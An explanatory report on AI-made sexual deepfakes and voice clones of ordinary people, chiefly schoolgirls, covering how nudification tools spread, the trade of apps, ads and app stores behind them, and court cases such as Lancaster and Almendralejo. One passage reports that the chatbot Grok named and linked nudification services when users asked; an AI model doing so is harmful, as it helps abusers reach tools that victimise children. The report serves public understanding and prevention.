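# Synthetic Media Abuse of Ordinary People in Schools and Workplaces

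## What synthetic media abuse is and how it reached ordinary people

Synthetic media abuse is the use of AI-made images, video or audio of a real person to humiliate, defame, threaten or defraud that person. The first victims to draw notice were famous. In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" began posting videos in which he had put film actresses' faces onto porn performers' bodies, and Vice reporters tracked him down that December. The victims now include schoolchildren. Focal News' *Union County Mothers Speak Out After AI-Generated Nude Images of Their Daughters* (2026) quotes two mothers in North Carolina who say two classmates used an app or website to turn an end-of-season softball photograph of their daughters, aged 13 and 14, into a nude picture and passed it around the school. The sheriff's office charged both boys with second-degree sexual exploitation of a minor.

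### The terms

Several of the terms below are used more broadly or loosely elsewhere. The first definition refers to generative models, which are programs that learn from many examples to produce new images, sound or text of the same kind.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic media | Images, video or audio that a generative model produced or altered | A video of a manager giving a speech she never gave |
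| Sexual deepfake | A synthetic nude or sexual image or video of a real, identifiable person, made without that person's consent | A face from a staff directory on a porn performer's body |
| Nudification tool | An app, website or bot that turns an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude | A phone app that a student runs on a classmate's team photo |
| Voice cloning | Generating speech in a particular person's voice from a sample recording | A phone call in which a "kidnapped" son begs his parents to pay |
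| Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) | Real or synthetic sexual images of a person, made or shared without that person's consent | A former partner's private photo, or a fake of one, in a group chat |
| Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) | Sexual imagery of a person under 18; US federal law and many others include AI-made images of real children | A fake nude of a 14-year-old |
| Sextortion | Threatening to release a sexual image, real or fake, to obtain money, more images or compliance | A stranger makes a fake nude from a boy's profile picture and demands money to keep it private |

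The terms overlap a good deal. The softball picture was made with a nudification tool and is a sexual deepfake, which makes it NCII, and because of the girls' ages it is also CSAM. If the boys had demanded something for keeping it quiet, the case would also be sextortion. A faked recording of a boss usually fits none of the sexual categories, and the harm is to reputation and livelihood. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) sorts the harms that fake content does to individuals into defamation, psychological abuse, fraud and blackmail, and notes that the victims of psychological abuse are often children.

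None of the definitions requires that anyone be fooled. This matters most for sexual deepfakes, which can do harm as long as viewers recognise the person. Bengio and colleagues point out that some content does harm even when everyone knows it is synthetic, so better detection cannot be the whole remedy. With a faked recording of a boss, by contrast, most of the damage goes away if listeners know it is fake.

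### From film actresses to classmates

At first, famous people were easier to target because a face-swap required so many pictures. In late 2017, making one took hundreds of images, days of processing, technical skill and an expensive graphics card, according to Vice's *This Horrifying App Undresses a Photo of Any Woman*. Actresses, unlike most people, already had hundreds of public pictures.

Makers began targeting people they knew within weeks, rather than after years of faking celebrities. By the middle of January 2018 hobbyists on Reddit had built the method into an application that required no programming. Engadget's *AI-powered face swapping has taken a dystopian turn* (2018) reports that by 26 January people were using it to make videos of their friends and acquaintances. In IBTimes UK's *Deepfakes* one chat-room user describes collecting hundreds of photographs from a classmate's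 Instagram and Facebook pages, and another wants a video of an ex-girlfriend. Labour still limited the practice, because the application had reduced the skill required but not the number of photographs, so a private target had to be someone who posted a lot. People could also pay others to do the work. In January 2019 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported a growing number of fakes of private women, whom the requesters described as coworkers, classmates and friends, at a going rate of about $20 each.

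The first undressing software needed only one photograph of a woman, where earlier methods had needed hundreds. In June 2019 an anonymous programmer began selling a desktop program that turned a picture of a clothed woman into a fake nude in about 30 seconds. Vice's reporters found that it installed like any other application and required no expertise. A free version covered part of the output with a watermark, while a $50 version added only a small stamp, which the reporters thought a user could easily crop out. The results were passable with a sharp, well-lit picture of a woman in a bikini but bad with odd angles or low resolution, and the program worked only on women. Katelyn Bowden, who ran a campaign against revenge porn, told Vice that anyone could now become a victim "without ever having taken a nude photo".

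The programmer withdrew the software within days. BBC's *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down* quotes the developers' explanation: "The probability that people will misuse it is too high". He had earlier given Vice a common defense of such tools: "If I don't do it, someone else will do it in a year." He was roughly right about the timing. In October 2020, the security firm Sensity's *Automating Image Abuse* described a Telegram bot that did the same thing for free through a simple smartphone interface. But Rappler reported that the bot ran on an evolved version of the program he had released, which rather weakens his excuse.

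The bot was free, and because it ran on the operator's machines, users no longer needed a good computer either. ASIS International's *Deepfake Bot Creates Pornographic Images of Thousands of Women* reports that by the end of July 2020, users had publicly shared fake nudes of about 104,852 women, and that 70 percent of the targets were private individuals. That percentage is based on self-reports from the bot's users, most of whom were in Russia, so it describes only this service. Sensity's report from the year before found that users mainly targeted celebrities, though it covered deepfake videos and so is not strictly comparable. Sensity's chief executive, Giorgio Patrini, told BuzzFeed News' *Thousands Of Women Have No Idea* that so many private people were targeted because a single Facebook profile picture was enough to make a fake.

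Nudification tools became easier to build in 2022, when developers began to publish capable general-purpose image models that anyone could download. The programmer of 2019 had trained his software on more than 10,000 nude photographs, but toolmakers could now start from one of these models. They are called open-weight models because anyone can run their trained parameters on their own machine and modify them. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, where the provider can refuse a request, log it or cut the user off. Bengio and colleagues note that malicious actors can get around the filters and rules on open-weight models. Hardly anyone became a new potential target in 2022, because one photograph was already enough to make a fake, but the fakes did become more convincing. When Bengio and colleagues gave the same harmless prompt to leading image generators released between March 2022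 and November 2025, the later models produced far more realistic pictures. It is harder to say how much of the later abuse goes back to the open models, because news reports of particular cases tend to mention "an app" without identifying the model it uses.

By 2023 children were making fake nudes too. That September, girls in Almendralejo, a Spanish town of about 35,000 people, found fake nudes of themselves on their phones. Euronews (2023) reported that teenagers they knew had taken clothed photographs from Instagram, put them through an AI app and shared the results in WhatsApp groups. More than 20 girls between 11 and 17 went to the authorities, according to 1News' *AI-generated nude images spread at Spain school, parents outraged* (2023). Miriam Al Adib, a gynaecologist and the mother of one of the girls, spoke out on Instagram, and the case became the first from a school to get worldwide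 attention. She told Reuters, in *Spanish prosecutor to probe AI-generated images of naked minors* (2023), that she could tell the picture was fake only because she knew her daughter's body.

Once fake nudes took almost no skill or money to make, one person could make them in large numbers. Two boys at a private school in Pennsylvania made 350 of their classmates and received probation in March 2026 (Scolforo, 2026, *Two private school boys get probation for using AI*). At the 2019 price of $20 each, those images would have cost $7,000. The news site Indicator has mapped 88 school cases in 28 countries, counting only those reported in the press.

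Audio fakes came last. In January 2024 a recording spread online in which the principal of Pikesville High School in Maryland seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks, and in April police charged the school's athletic director over it. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, explained the method in *Disgruntled high school athletic director uses AI to clone principal's voice* (Finley, 2024). A user uploads 30 seconds of someone's speech, perhaps from a voicemail or a social media post, to an online service that is free or costs a few dollars a month, and then types the words for the cloned voice to speak. Farid had not confirmed that the entire Pikesville clip was AI-generated. High school students in Carmel, New York, had already made a deepfake video of a principal in March 2023, but the Pikesville case matters to the timeline because anyone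 whose voice is on an answering machine could now be a target. Farid told AFP, in a report carried by NDTV, that the threat had moved from presidents and pop stars to principals, 15-year-olds, bosses and grandmothers.

### What is different about a private target

In schools the maker is often in the same classroom as the victim, along with the maker's friends, whereas the man who made fakes of actresses presumably never met them. 404 Media's *How Deepfakes Tore a High School Apart* follows a case at Radnor High School in Pennsylvania in which a freshman allegedly made sexual images of five girls at his school. He stayed away the next morning, but the girls came in, as did his friends, who according to one of the girls were defending him and denying that they had seen anything. Williamson's *Mass distribution of AI-edited photos of underage girls* describes parents in Almendralejo whose son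 administered the chat where the pictures circulated and whose 12-year-old daughter was among the victims. At Pikesville the recording surfaced after the principal had raised concerns about the athletic director's work. These relationships can supply a motive, and they make the aftermath worse because the victim may have to keep seeing the maker, though they also shorten the list of suspects.

Private victims also face a different audience. Most people who see a fake of a film star are strangers to her, and many know that such fakes are common, while a schoolgirl regularly sees the people who viewed hers. Indicator quotes the parents of one teenager who became afraid to go to the grocery store or the pharmacy in case other customers had seen the images. Even those closest to a victim may have to ask whether the images are real. One of the North Carolina mothers asked her daughter whether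 she had posed nude, and told Focal News she felt guilty for asking. Private victims are not worse off in every respect, since fakes of a celebrity reach more people and stay easier to find for years. But a private fake can also spread beyond its community, as the Pikesville clip did when users shared it more than 27,000 times.

A public figure has staff to issue a denial and reporters with a professional reason to check the claim. The Pikesville principal had some similar support, which is unusual for an ordinary person. *Deepfakes Expose Public School Employees to New Threats* (Banerji, 2024) reports that his union said from the start that the audio was fake, brought in AI experts and arranged a polygraph test. He was nevertheless on leave from January to April, while he and his family received threats. Children have much less support. When students at a Louisiana middle school began talking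 about fake nudes of a 13-year-old and her friends, the girls went first to a guidance counselor and then to a sheriff's deputy, according to Hollingsworth and Brook (2025) of the Associated Press. The 13-year-old later got into a fight with a boy she accused of making the images, and the school expelled her for it before the authorities charged two boys, according to Education Week (2025).

That expulsion points to the last difference. When a fake of a senator appears, the public can take weeks to judge it. A school or an employer has to decide within days what to do about its own students or staff, often before anyone knows the facts. With a recording, the urgent question is whether the person said the words, and the danger is believing a forgery. With a sexual deepfake, the victim usually says at once that the picture is false, and officials can wrongly treat that as the end of the matter.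 In one Seattle suburb, Scientific American reported, school officials did not think such images worth reporting to the police because they were fake. The harder facts to establish are who made the images, what they showed and who has them. At Radnor, the boy admitted to making videos milder than the ones the girls' parents believed existed. The app was gone from his phone, and police told the parents that they had not subpoenaed the app or any social media company, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, which left no way of knowing what he had made.

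## How fake nudes are made and how people find the tools

The app missing from the boy's phone at Radnor was probably little more than a simple interface to an image model that someone else had built. The trade in such apps now includes suppliers, advertisers and sales agents, and a 13-year-old can get access to them without much trouble.

### From photograph to fake

A nudification tool keeps the face, hair and background of a photograph and uses a model to replace the clothed parts with an invented body that suits the pose, build, skin tone and light. A phone does something similar when it removes a stranger from a holiday photograph and fills in the beach behind. The model learned how bodies usually look from a great many pictures. The photograph does not show what the person looks like undressed, and a user who runs it through the tool twice will usually get two different bodies.

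A girl who says a fake nude is not of her is right about the body, but the face is hers, and her classmates recognise it and often the place too. Warnings against sending nudes can help protect her from a vengeful ex-boyfriend, but not from fake nudes, which can be made without any intimate picture of her. Posting fewer photographs does not help much either, since one is enough and somebody else can supply it, such as a team photograph or a yearbook picture.

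The invented body is based on the images used to train the tool. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites research that found pornography, NCII and known CSAM in widely used collections of training images. A fake nude of one person may therefore draw on pictures of other people who never agreed to this use. Training also limits what a tool can do. The 2019 undressing program failed on men because its maker had trained it only on images of women.

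Some apps instead automate the older face-swap, putting the victim's face onto a ready-made picture or clip of somebody else. In June 2025, Indicator reported that a growing number of services could turn a single photograph into a short explicit video.

### The chain behind an app

Ding and colleagues give the most complete account of the trade. They reviewed more than a hundred sources from researchers, journalists, campaigners and lawmakers, and sorted the technologies involved into 11 kinds, including only those whose role several sources documented. The chain below condenses their account to seven links and adds the money involved.

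| Link | What it supplies | Who earns | Where to cut it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image models and their training pictures | The ability to draw a realistic body | Few people directly, since open-weight models are usually free to download | Filtering the training pictures before release; nobody can recall copies afterwards |
| Modified models and the sites that share them | Versions tuned for nudity or for one person's likeness | Some makers sell their versions | Bans on models of real people |
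| Websites, apps and chat bots | A simple way to upload a photograph | Operators, through subscriptions and credits | Shutting down the service |
| App stores | Downloads and an appearance of safety | The stores, which take a share of sales | Checks that continue after approval |
| Advertisers, search engines and referral schemes | Customers | Platforms, advertising agencies and people who post links | Rejecting known advertisers and domains |
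| Hosting and sign-in firms | Servers and easy log-in | Hosting firms, through fees | Closing accounts |
| Payment firms | A way to charge | Payment firms, through fees | Refusing the merchant |

A map like this shows which links exist, but not how much passes along them. The biggest gap is in what is known about which image models the apps use. Ding and colleagues know of no study that connects particular models to the apps, and the apps' operators say that they use AI but not whose. The debate over open-weight release therefore lacks evidence on this link.

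Researchers know more about the modified versions. Ding and colleagues cite a count of almost 35,000 on model-sharing sites, most of them sexual and most depicting women. In spring 2025 one of the largest of these sites banned models of real people. Users had downloaded more than 5,000 of the models, and they reposted them on another site.

### The forums

Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, studied the people who swap these files and the advice that goes with them. They collected 282,154 comments from a recurring thread on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit forums devoted to AI-made sexual content, all dated between 9 June and 21 November 2025. They read the text but opened no images. For 4chan, two researchers labelled 400 posts by hand and then trained software to label the rest. On 200 further posts, the software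 scored 0.85 out of 1 at identifying the type of poster and 0.68 at identifying what the poster was doing, so the counts of actions are less reliable.

People used the two sites differently. On 4chan, they mostly wanted to learn to make fakes themselves, and three quarters of the requests for resources were for tools to run independently. Only 62 of the 17,702 requests for someone else to make a fake got one in reply. The true number is presumably higher, because the software's errors were mostly missed labels, but the gap between requests and fakes is very wide.

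Some users, whom Medeiros and colleagues call educators, teach others how to make fakes. They wrote only 1.3% of the comments. Among the few users who posted under a name, 71 started in another role, usually just chatting, and later began posting fakes. Forty of the 71 had dealt with an educator first. Medeiros and colleagues conclude that targeting the exchange of tools and instruction may deter more than targeting the pictures. The figure is suggestive, but without a count of the people who talked to an educator and never made a fake, it cannot show that the teaching made the difference. Users who pick a name on an anonymous board are probably also the keenest.

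Most of this activity concerned celebrities. The guides led to 156 add-on files, each of which adapts a general model to one woman's likeness, and none of the 141 people targeted were men. Of all the posts, 1,259 (0.45%) targeted private individuals, but the method is easily applied to them. When one user asked how to make such images of people they knew, another replied that the same guide would work and claimed to have used it on every girl they knew.

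The Reddit half of the study is closer to the school cases, because the people who made the images at Almendralejo, in North Carolina and at Radnor used an app or website, as far as anyone has reported. On Reddit, 3,683 posts and comments mentioned one of 54 commercial nudification services. Only one of these posts and comments contained the word "consent", and two thirds carried a referral link, which rewards the poster when a newcomer signs up or pays. One offer gave two free credits for each friend who bought some. The typical promoter posted links only two or three times, so moderators would have no small group of main promoters to ban.

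### Advertisements, app stores and search

People who have never visited such a forum can find the same services through ads. In April 2026, Indicator found that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, was still running ads for a tool that Indicator had flagged several times. In September, *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* (Mantzarlis, 2026) documented at least 11,336 ads since February for websites that promise to undress people in photographs. Meta eventually removed 85.7% of them, though ads have usually reached some people before they are removed. At least 5,909 of the ads promoted domains or publishers that Indicator had already reported to the company.

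Meta answered that criminals were changing their tactics to evade its moderation, and there is some evidence for this. *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph* (Patane, 2026), a study for the research firm Graphika, describes ads that replaced explicit wording with hints and blurred pictures, and websites that showed automated checkers a harmless page. But these tactics do not explain why Meta kept accepting domains it already had on file.

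Meta's apps are blocked in China, so the company sells advertising there through a handful of chosen agencies. The Tech Transparency Project, a nonprofit that investigates large technology companies, traced more than 7,600 ads to one of these agencies, GatherOne, in *Meta’s Chinese Partner Behind Deluge of Nudify Ads* (2026). All were for apps that its researchers had confirmed could nudify women. Katie Paul, the project's director, told Mantzarlis that Meta could stop such ads before they run but would lose the income. Meta says it takes "aggressive steps" against them, and GatherOne says it has stopped accepting new advertising accounts for such services. The project's *Meta Ran Hundreds of Paid Ads with Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* (2026) documents more than 300 ads that contained CSAM, the vast majority promoting AI apps from China.

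App stores are supposed to vet the apps they sell, but developers can change an app after it is approved. Gangwar (2026), in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*, reports on a network of more than 400 apps and websites that pose as ordinary tools. The European nonprofit AI Forensics uncovered the network, and the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞*, describes one of its apps. People who installed it from the store's own page got a hairstyle and outfit editor, while people who arrived through an ad on Meta could get a screen for making sexual images. Apple said the developers had changed the content after approval, and it removed 19 apps. The 444 apps in the count were never all on sale at the same time. On 11 September 2026, 27 were still on Google's store and 21 on Apple's.

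Testers for the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026) opened four accounts in the name of a 13-year-old boy, two with each company, and turned on parental controls for one account at each. They searched for 14 terms, downloaded the first 15 results for each and tried them on AI-generated photographs of fictional women. The accounts could reach 135 apps capable of nudification, and every account could download dozens. Parental controls made little difference, even though they required a parent's approval for each download. Both stores base age ratings on what developers say about their own apps, so a parent might well have seen a photo editor rated suitable for a 13-year-old and approved it.

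In April 2026, the Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* found that the most obvious search words brought up nudify apps in the app stores, and that the search boxes suggested more. By October the stores had improved in one respect, as both companies blocked those words. Apple also added an explicit ban on apps that generate NCII to its rules three days after the project asked it to comment on the October findings.

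Promoters also try to get the tools into search results. Patane found advertising documents planted on dozens of university and government websites, including Harvard Business School's, because search engines tend to rank such sites higher. Other promoters used an AI writing tool to produce articles that linked to the service and were designed to rank highly, some of them supposedly about "teen safety". On X, about 45,000 accounts, very likely automated, promoted one service more than 74,000 times in 11 months, though the most active of them drew almost no response. Grok, the platform's chatbot, named and linked to services when users asked. Surveys of teenagers can show better than counts of ads whether teenagers find the tools through any of these routes.

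### What the trade earns

Operators mostly sell subscriptions or credits, and Patane found the credits sold under names such as coins, gems and "desires". One app that the Tech Transparency Project tried in July 2026 charged from €6.99 a week to €169.99 for lifetime access.

Estimates of the trade's size differ enormously. After Lakatos and Mantzarlis reviewed 85 websites for Indicator in July 2025, the publication put the trade's income at up to $36 million a year. Ding and colleagues repeat this upper bound as "over" $36 million. The 135 apps in the October 2026 test had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue, but these totals cover every use of the apps, and most people who install a photo or video editor presumably never use it to undress anyone. The same project's January 2026 count was 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue. The difference probably has more to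 do with which apps the testers included than with growth.

Website visits are a better guide, since people have few other reasons to use a site that only makes fake nudes. According to Indicator, ten of the leading sites drew more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. Affiliates earn a share of sales for bringing in customers. One service claims its affiliates have made $2.6 million, a figure Patane could not verify.

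### Cutting the links

Some of the companies that serve these websites are well known. From the source code of the 85 websites, Lakatos and Mantzarlis judged that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or delivery for 62 and that Google's sign-in worked on 53. Some of the sites also took card payments through PayPal, Coinbase or other firms, either directly or through an intermediary. Any of these companies could drop a customer at any time. In May 2025 MrDeepFakes, a site for sharing sexual deepfakes with more than 650,000 users, closed permanently after a service provider dropped it. The closure removed a place to share fakes, but Indicator concluded at the end of the year that making one was as easy as ever.

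Restricting advertising may be a more promising way to reduce traffic to some of these services. In January 2025, 404 Media reported that one nudification site got 90% of its traffic from Instagram ads. Promotion by users can also fall because of an operator's own decisions. The app that Reddit users promoted most changed its terms in October 2025 so that it could cancel their reward credits, and mentions of it fell sharply. Many of the remaining mentions were complaints about lost credits, and some users moved to other apps.

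The main uncertainty is how far people move elsewhere. Medeiros and colleagues saw mentions of tools on 4chan rise in July and August 2025 and suggest that the model-sharing site's ban had pushed users there. Their data cannot settle this because they began collecting in June, after the ban, and so have no earlier level for comparison. June is also only a partial month. My guess is that the two kinds of user differ.

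Deleting an app from a store doesn't affect someone who has a model and a guide on their own computer, but a schoolboy who found the app through an Instagram ad has to look for another and may not bother. Nobody has measured this, and Ding and colleagues list the knock-on effects of such measures as a subject for further study. Deletion also has a limited effect because the apps that Apple and Google removed during the October test kept working on the test phones.

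Legislators have mostly targeted individuals rather than the companies that help people make, find or share fake nudes. Ding and colleagues read 63 laws from 44 US states, as they stood in early May 2026, and found five that explicitly target technology companies. Two cover the platforms where images end up, and three cover the tools that make them. Minnesota then passed a law against nudification services. By the researchers' reading, none of the six laws covers advertising platforms, app stores, hosts or payment firms.

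## Students who make sexual deepfakes of classmates: what happens in a case

Juvenile court hearings are usually closed, so the public rarely learns how a school case ended. One exception is the case of two boys at Lancaster Country Day School, a private school west of Philadelphia, who made about 350 fake nudes of girls. The final hearings were open to the public because the charges would have been felonies for an adult. Police, parents and several of the girls have also described what happened, so public accounts cover the case from the first photographs to the sentence.

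### Lancaster Country Day School

The boys were 14 at the time. Scolforo reported from the sentencing that in 2023 and 2024 they took pictures of girls from Instagram, TikTok, yearbooks, school photos and FaceTime chats. In Fortune's *AI porn scandal targeting underage girls rocks Pennsylvania school* (2025), one mother said that the fakes of her 14-year-old daughter came mainly from public photographs on the school's Instagram page, along with a screenshot of a FaceTime call. Her daughter could have been a target even if all her own accounts were private.

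The Lancaster County District Attorney's Office, which announced the first charges, identified 60 victims, all female. Forty-eight were students at the school. The other 12 were students' acquaintances who happened to appear in the photographs the boys used, so some may never have met either boy. The boys got around the app's waiting period between pictures by signing up more than once.

They exchanged the images in a private Discord chat, where they wrote that the pictures were for both of them to "enjoy". The makers in Almendralejo and North Carolina passed their pictures around, but the Lancaster boys seem to have meant to keep theirs to themselves. In November 2023, one of them mistakenly sent an image to a chat with other students at the school. One of those students deleted it and removed him from the group.

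That month, somebody used Safe2Say Something, the state's anonymous tip line for school safety, to report a student who was rumoured to have AI-altered nudes of other students. The rumour was correct. The tip went to the school, whose head later told police that the boy had denied it, according to an affidavit described in Scolforo's *A teen boy has been removed from school* (2024). The school did not call the police, and the boys went on making images until May 2024, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Lancaster County teens who created AI nude images of classmates* (2026). Many of the families believe that an early call would have spared some of the girls. They are probably right, though the prosecutors' total does not separate the images made before the tip from those made after it.

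The girls found out in May. One mother told The Philadelphia Inquirer, in *Two Lancaster students were charged with 59 counts of sexual abuse* (2024), that she picked her daughter up from school and found her crying over "naked pictures of me at school". The mother told the principal that she would contact the police if the school did not. A parent reported the images on 29 May, according to the families' court complaint as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Lancaster Country Day School Sued Over AI Deepfake Images of Students* (2026). The school made a report to the state's child abuse hotline on 4 June, more than six months after the tip.

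Police seized a phone in August 2024, and a search of Discord's records found 347 images and videos. For months, police suspected only one boy. The other boy had been friends for years with one of the girls in the pictures, and he continued to text her and visit her house until early November. She described this to a local newspaper in an interview carried by The Star's *Student in US who experienced 'deepest violation' from AI nudes speaks out* (2024). Another girl told the court that one of the boys had shown "fake empathy" while girls confided in him about the images.

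Prosecutors charged both boys in December 2024. On 12 March 2026 the boys, by then 16, admitted to 59 felony counts of sexual abuse of children for manufacturing CSAM, along with conspiracy and a misdemeanour, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *2 Teenagers Admit in Juvenile Court to Numerous Felonies* (2026). The 59 counts match the number of victims under 18. The original charges also included 59 counts each of possessing and disseminating the images.

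On 25 March, the court sentenced each boy to six months of juvenile probation and 60 hours of community service, and barred both from contacting the victims. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *2 Teens in Lancaster Co. Juvenile Court Ordered to Serve Probation* lists a $12,000 payment to victims for counselling, but does not make clear whether each boy owes that sum or the two owe it together. Split evenly among 59 girls, that is roughly $200 each if they owe it together or $400 if each owes it, which would not pay for much counselling. The judge said that neither boy had apologised and that, as adults, they would probably have gone to state prison. If they stay out of trouble, the court can erase the case from their records after two years.

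The sentence came 28 months after the tip. Law360's *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students* reports that families are now in federal court, suing the school and several AI companies that they cannot yet name.

### Four other cases

The Spanish case took about nine months. *¿Es posible sancionar penalmente en España la difusión de las deepfakes pornográficas?* (Sánchez Benítez, 2025) gives the facts as the juvenile court in Badajoz found them. Fifteen boys in Almendralejo used at least two apps and shared the results in two WhatsApp groups. The court counted 20 victims aged 11 to 15, slightly fewer and younger than the press had reported. The mothers had made a joint complaint, according to Ara's *Groundbreaking sanction* (2025). In June 2024 the court held the boys responsible for 20 counts of distributing child pornography and 20 of degrading treatment.

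The judge gave the boys a year's supervised probation with mandatory lessons on sex and relationships, responsible use of technology, and equality. The authorities wiped the boys' phones before returning them, but this did not remove any copies that other members of the two groups had saved. The judgment awards the girls no damages, which Sánchez Benítez finds surprising. In 2025 Spain's data protection agency fined one of the boys €2,000, reasoning that a person's face is personal data, and his family paid a reduced €1,200.

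Also in 2023, boys at Westfield High School in New Jersey reportedly targeted more than 30 girls with sexual deepfakes, according to Scientific American. The district says that it notified the police immediately, opened an investigation and offered group counselling to the sophomore class. *AI-generated nude images of teen girls spur families to push for protections* (Hadero, 2023) reports that Dorota Mani and her 14-year-old daughter, one of the victims, have campaigned publicly for better protection. But five months after the images surfaced, Mani told the school board that it was trying to make the incident "vanish into thin air", according to The New York Times' *Teen Girls Confront an Epidemic of Deepfake Nudes in Schools* (2024).

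The two most recent cases are from 2026. In Edmonton, Canada, students complained to their school, and a teacher told the police in late March. By mid-June, police had charged two 14-year-old boys with making and possessing child sexual exploitation material, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *Boys charged after exploitative images of girls at Edmonton school* (2026). They also charged the boys with voyeurism because several students had been photographed without their consent, so the boys did not depend on pictures the girls had posted. In Germany, a head teacher called in the police over two pupils suspected of spreading AI-made nudes of girls at the school, as News4teachers' *Schüler produzieren und verbreiten KI-Nacktbilder von Mitschülerinnen* (2026) reported in June.

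| Case | Girls shown | How the images surfaced | When the police learned | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lancaster, US, 2023–24 | 60, of whom 59 were under 18 | A boy sent one to the wrong chat, and a tip followed | About six months after the tip, from a parent | Two boys: six months' probation, 60 hours' service, $12,000 to victims |
| Almendralejo, Spain, 2023 | 20 | They spread through two WhatsApp groups | Within weeks, from the mothers | Fifteen boys: a year's supervised probation with lessons |
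| Westfield, US, 2023 | Reportedly more than 30 | They circulated among students | At once, by the district's account | Unclear for the boys |
| Edmonton, Canada, 2026 | "Several" | Students complained to the school | Late March, from a teacher | Two boys charged |
| Germany, 2026 | Unclear | Pupils allegedly spread them | After the head of the school learned of them; dates unclear | Police investigating |

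The numbers of victims are not strictly comparable because they come from different stages of the cases. The Lancaster mother who went to the principal first heard of about ten other girls, and police later found 60 victims. Scolforo reported at the sentencing that police had still not identified others. An early count like the one from Edmonton is therefore best read as a minimum. Some totals from longer inquiries are also high. Four boys in Cascade, Iowa, face juvenile charges over images of 44 girls, according to *The Deepfake Dilemma* (2025), published by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The girls say the school's notice to their parents came with a warning not to talk about it.

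In all five cases in the table, the suspects are boys and the victims are girls, and where it is known how the images came to light, other students saw or heard of them before any adult did. The cases differ mostly in how adults responded. Charges vary widely, even within Pennsylvania, where the two Lancaster boys faced 59 felony counts each, the Radnor boy faced a charge of harassment, and police charged two students in the Council Rock district with unlawful dissemination of sexually explicit material by a minor, according to the Inquirer. Differences in the images may partly explain this, since the Radnor boy admitted only to making fairly mild videos, but what police can establish about the images depends on where they look.

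In Lancaster, the evidence survived a six-month delay because Discord still had the conversations. At Radnor, police had not subpoenaed any such records. Questioning the suspect is a poor substitute for them. The Lancaster boy denied everything, and 404 Media published messages in which the Radnor boy told a friend that he had admitted spending the money but had not admitted what he bought with it.

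Calling the police quickly matters more for stopping students who are still making images, as the boys in Lancaster were, than for securing a heavier sentence. The slowest report in the table led to felony admissions, and the fastest led to no publicly known outcome.

### What the images did to the girls

The investigation and the sentencing hearing were necessary, but they added to what the girls went through. Police had to establish whom each picture showed, so they asked the girls to look. The student whose friend had made some of the images had known about them since May 2024 but first saw them that November, in a detective's office, with a stack of paper about a foot high on the table. Each girl had her own folder, and hers was as thick as a book. Seeing the pictures upset her, but she was also relieved to know at last what they looked like. Parents had to look as well. At the sentencing,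 girls described the shock of identifying their own faces in pornographic pictures for detectives, and one told the judge how excruciating it was to bring the feelings up again.

Girls told the court about anxiety attacks, loss of trust and trouble concentrating on schoolwork. One said all of her friends had changed schools and that she "needed trauma therapy to even walk around my neighborhood". The student interviewed by the local newspaper said some classmates had panic attacks that forced them to leave class, while others became depressed or stopped eating. The mother quoted by Fortune knew of girls who avoided school or needed medical care.

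Nobody can tell the girls who still has the pictures. Girls told the court they fear the images may surface someday, and one mother worries about college and a first job, when new people would have no way of knowing whether the pictures were real. The student said of the images, "They're either found or they're gone." Kristen Zaleski, a therapist at a University of Southern California clinic who treats victims of sexual deepfakes, was not involved in the case but told the same newspaper that a rape has a start and an end, whereas for digital sexual violence "there's a start time, but it never ends". She considers it the hardest form of sexual trauma to recover from. Her patients are presumably the people worst affected, since others have less reason to see a therapist.

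The same caution applies to the court statements, because they came from girls who chose to give them. A lawyer for some of the victims, quoted in WHYY's *Pa. teens get probation after using AI to create fake nudes* (2026), said the girls' reactions had varied. The student with the book-thick folder had not sought counselling when the newspaper spoke to her. She said she was not very self-conscious and was content as long as she knew the images were fake, though it upset her that other people might not know.

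Support seems to have helped the victims. Girls who had barely known each other became close after the school brought them together in May. In November 2024, most of the 225 students in the upper school walked out to protest how the school had handled the case, and some teachers joined them. The student said that this comforted her and many of the others. Not every victim gets such support. Classmates mocked the Louisiana girl whose school expelled her after a fight over the images.

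The testimony shows that fake images seriously harmed a good number of girls at one school. It doesn't establish what share of victims suffer this way or for how long. That would require following a whole group of victims for years and comparing them with their classmates, which nobody has done.

### The claim that a fake harms no one

Some adults, including the school officials near Seattle, have acted as if a fake did not count. The argument for this view is that no camera was present and the body is invented, so the picture reveals nothing about the girl and is at worst an insult, like a crude drawing of her passed around the class.

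A sexual deepfake can humiliate a girl without revealing anything true about her. Sánchez Benítez thinks privacy offences are the wrong charge in Spain because a fake exposes nothing private. He argues that the offence is degrading treatment, because the image turns the girl into an object. The court in Badajoz took a similar approach, finding that the spread of the pictures had caused the girls humiliation and distress.

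The comparison with a drawing also fails because nobody who sees a drawing wonders whether the girl posed for it. One of the Lancaster mothers described the fakes as "you but with additions" that could pass for the girl's own body, and another said that anyone who did not know the story could take them for real photographs. In Almendralejo, one girl swore to her parents that she had done nothing, according to press reports that Sánchez Benítez cites. A girl who feels she has to convince her own parents can hardly expect to convince everyone else who might see the picture in later years.

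Knowing that an image is fake helps in some cases, as the student with the thick folder found. But she still felt that a friend of several years had betrayed her, and that hurt did not depend on whether anyone was fooled. "It just feels like he didn't value me at all," she said.

In a 2024 survey of young people by Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, 84% said that sexual deepfakes harm the person shown. These are opinions, so they don't show how much harm the images do, but they make it harder to argue that adults are reading harm into something teenagers regard as a joke.

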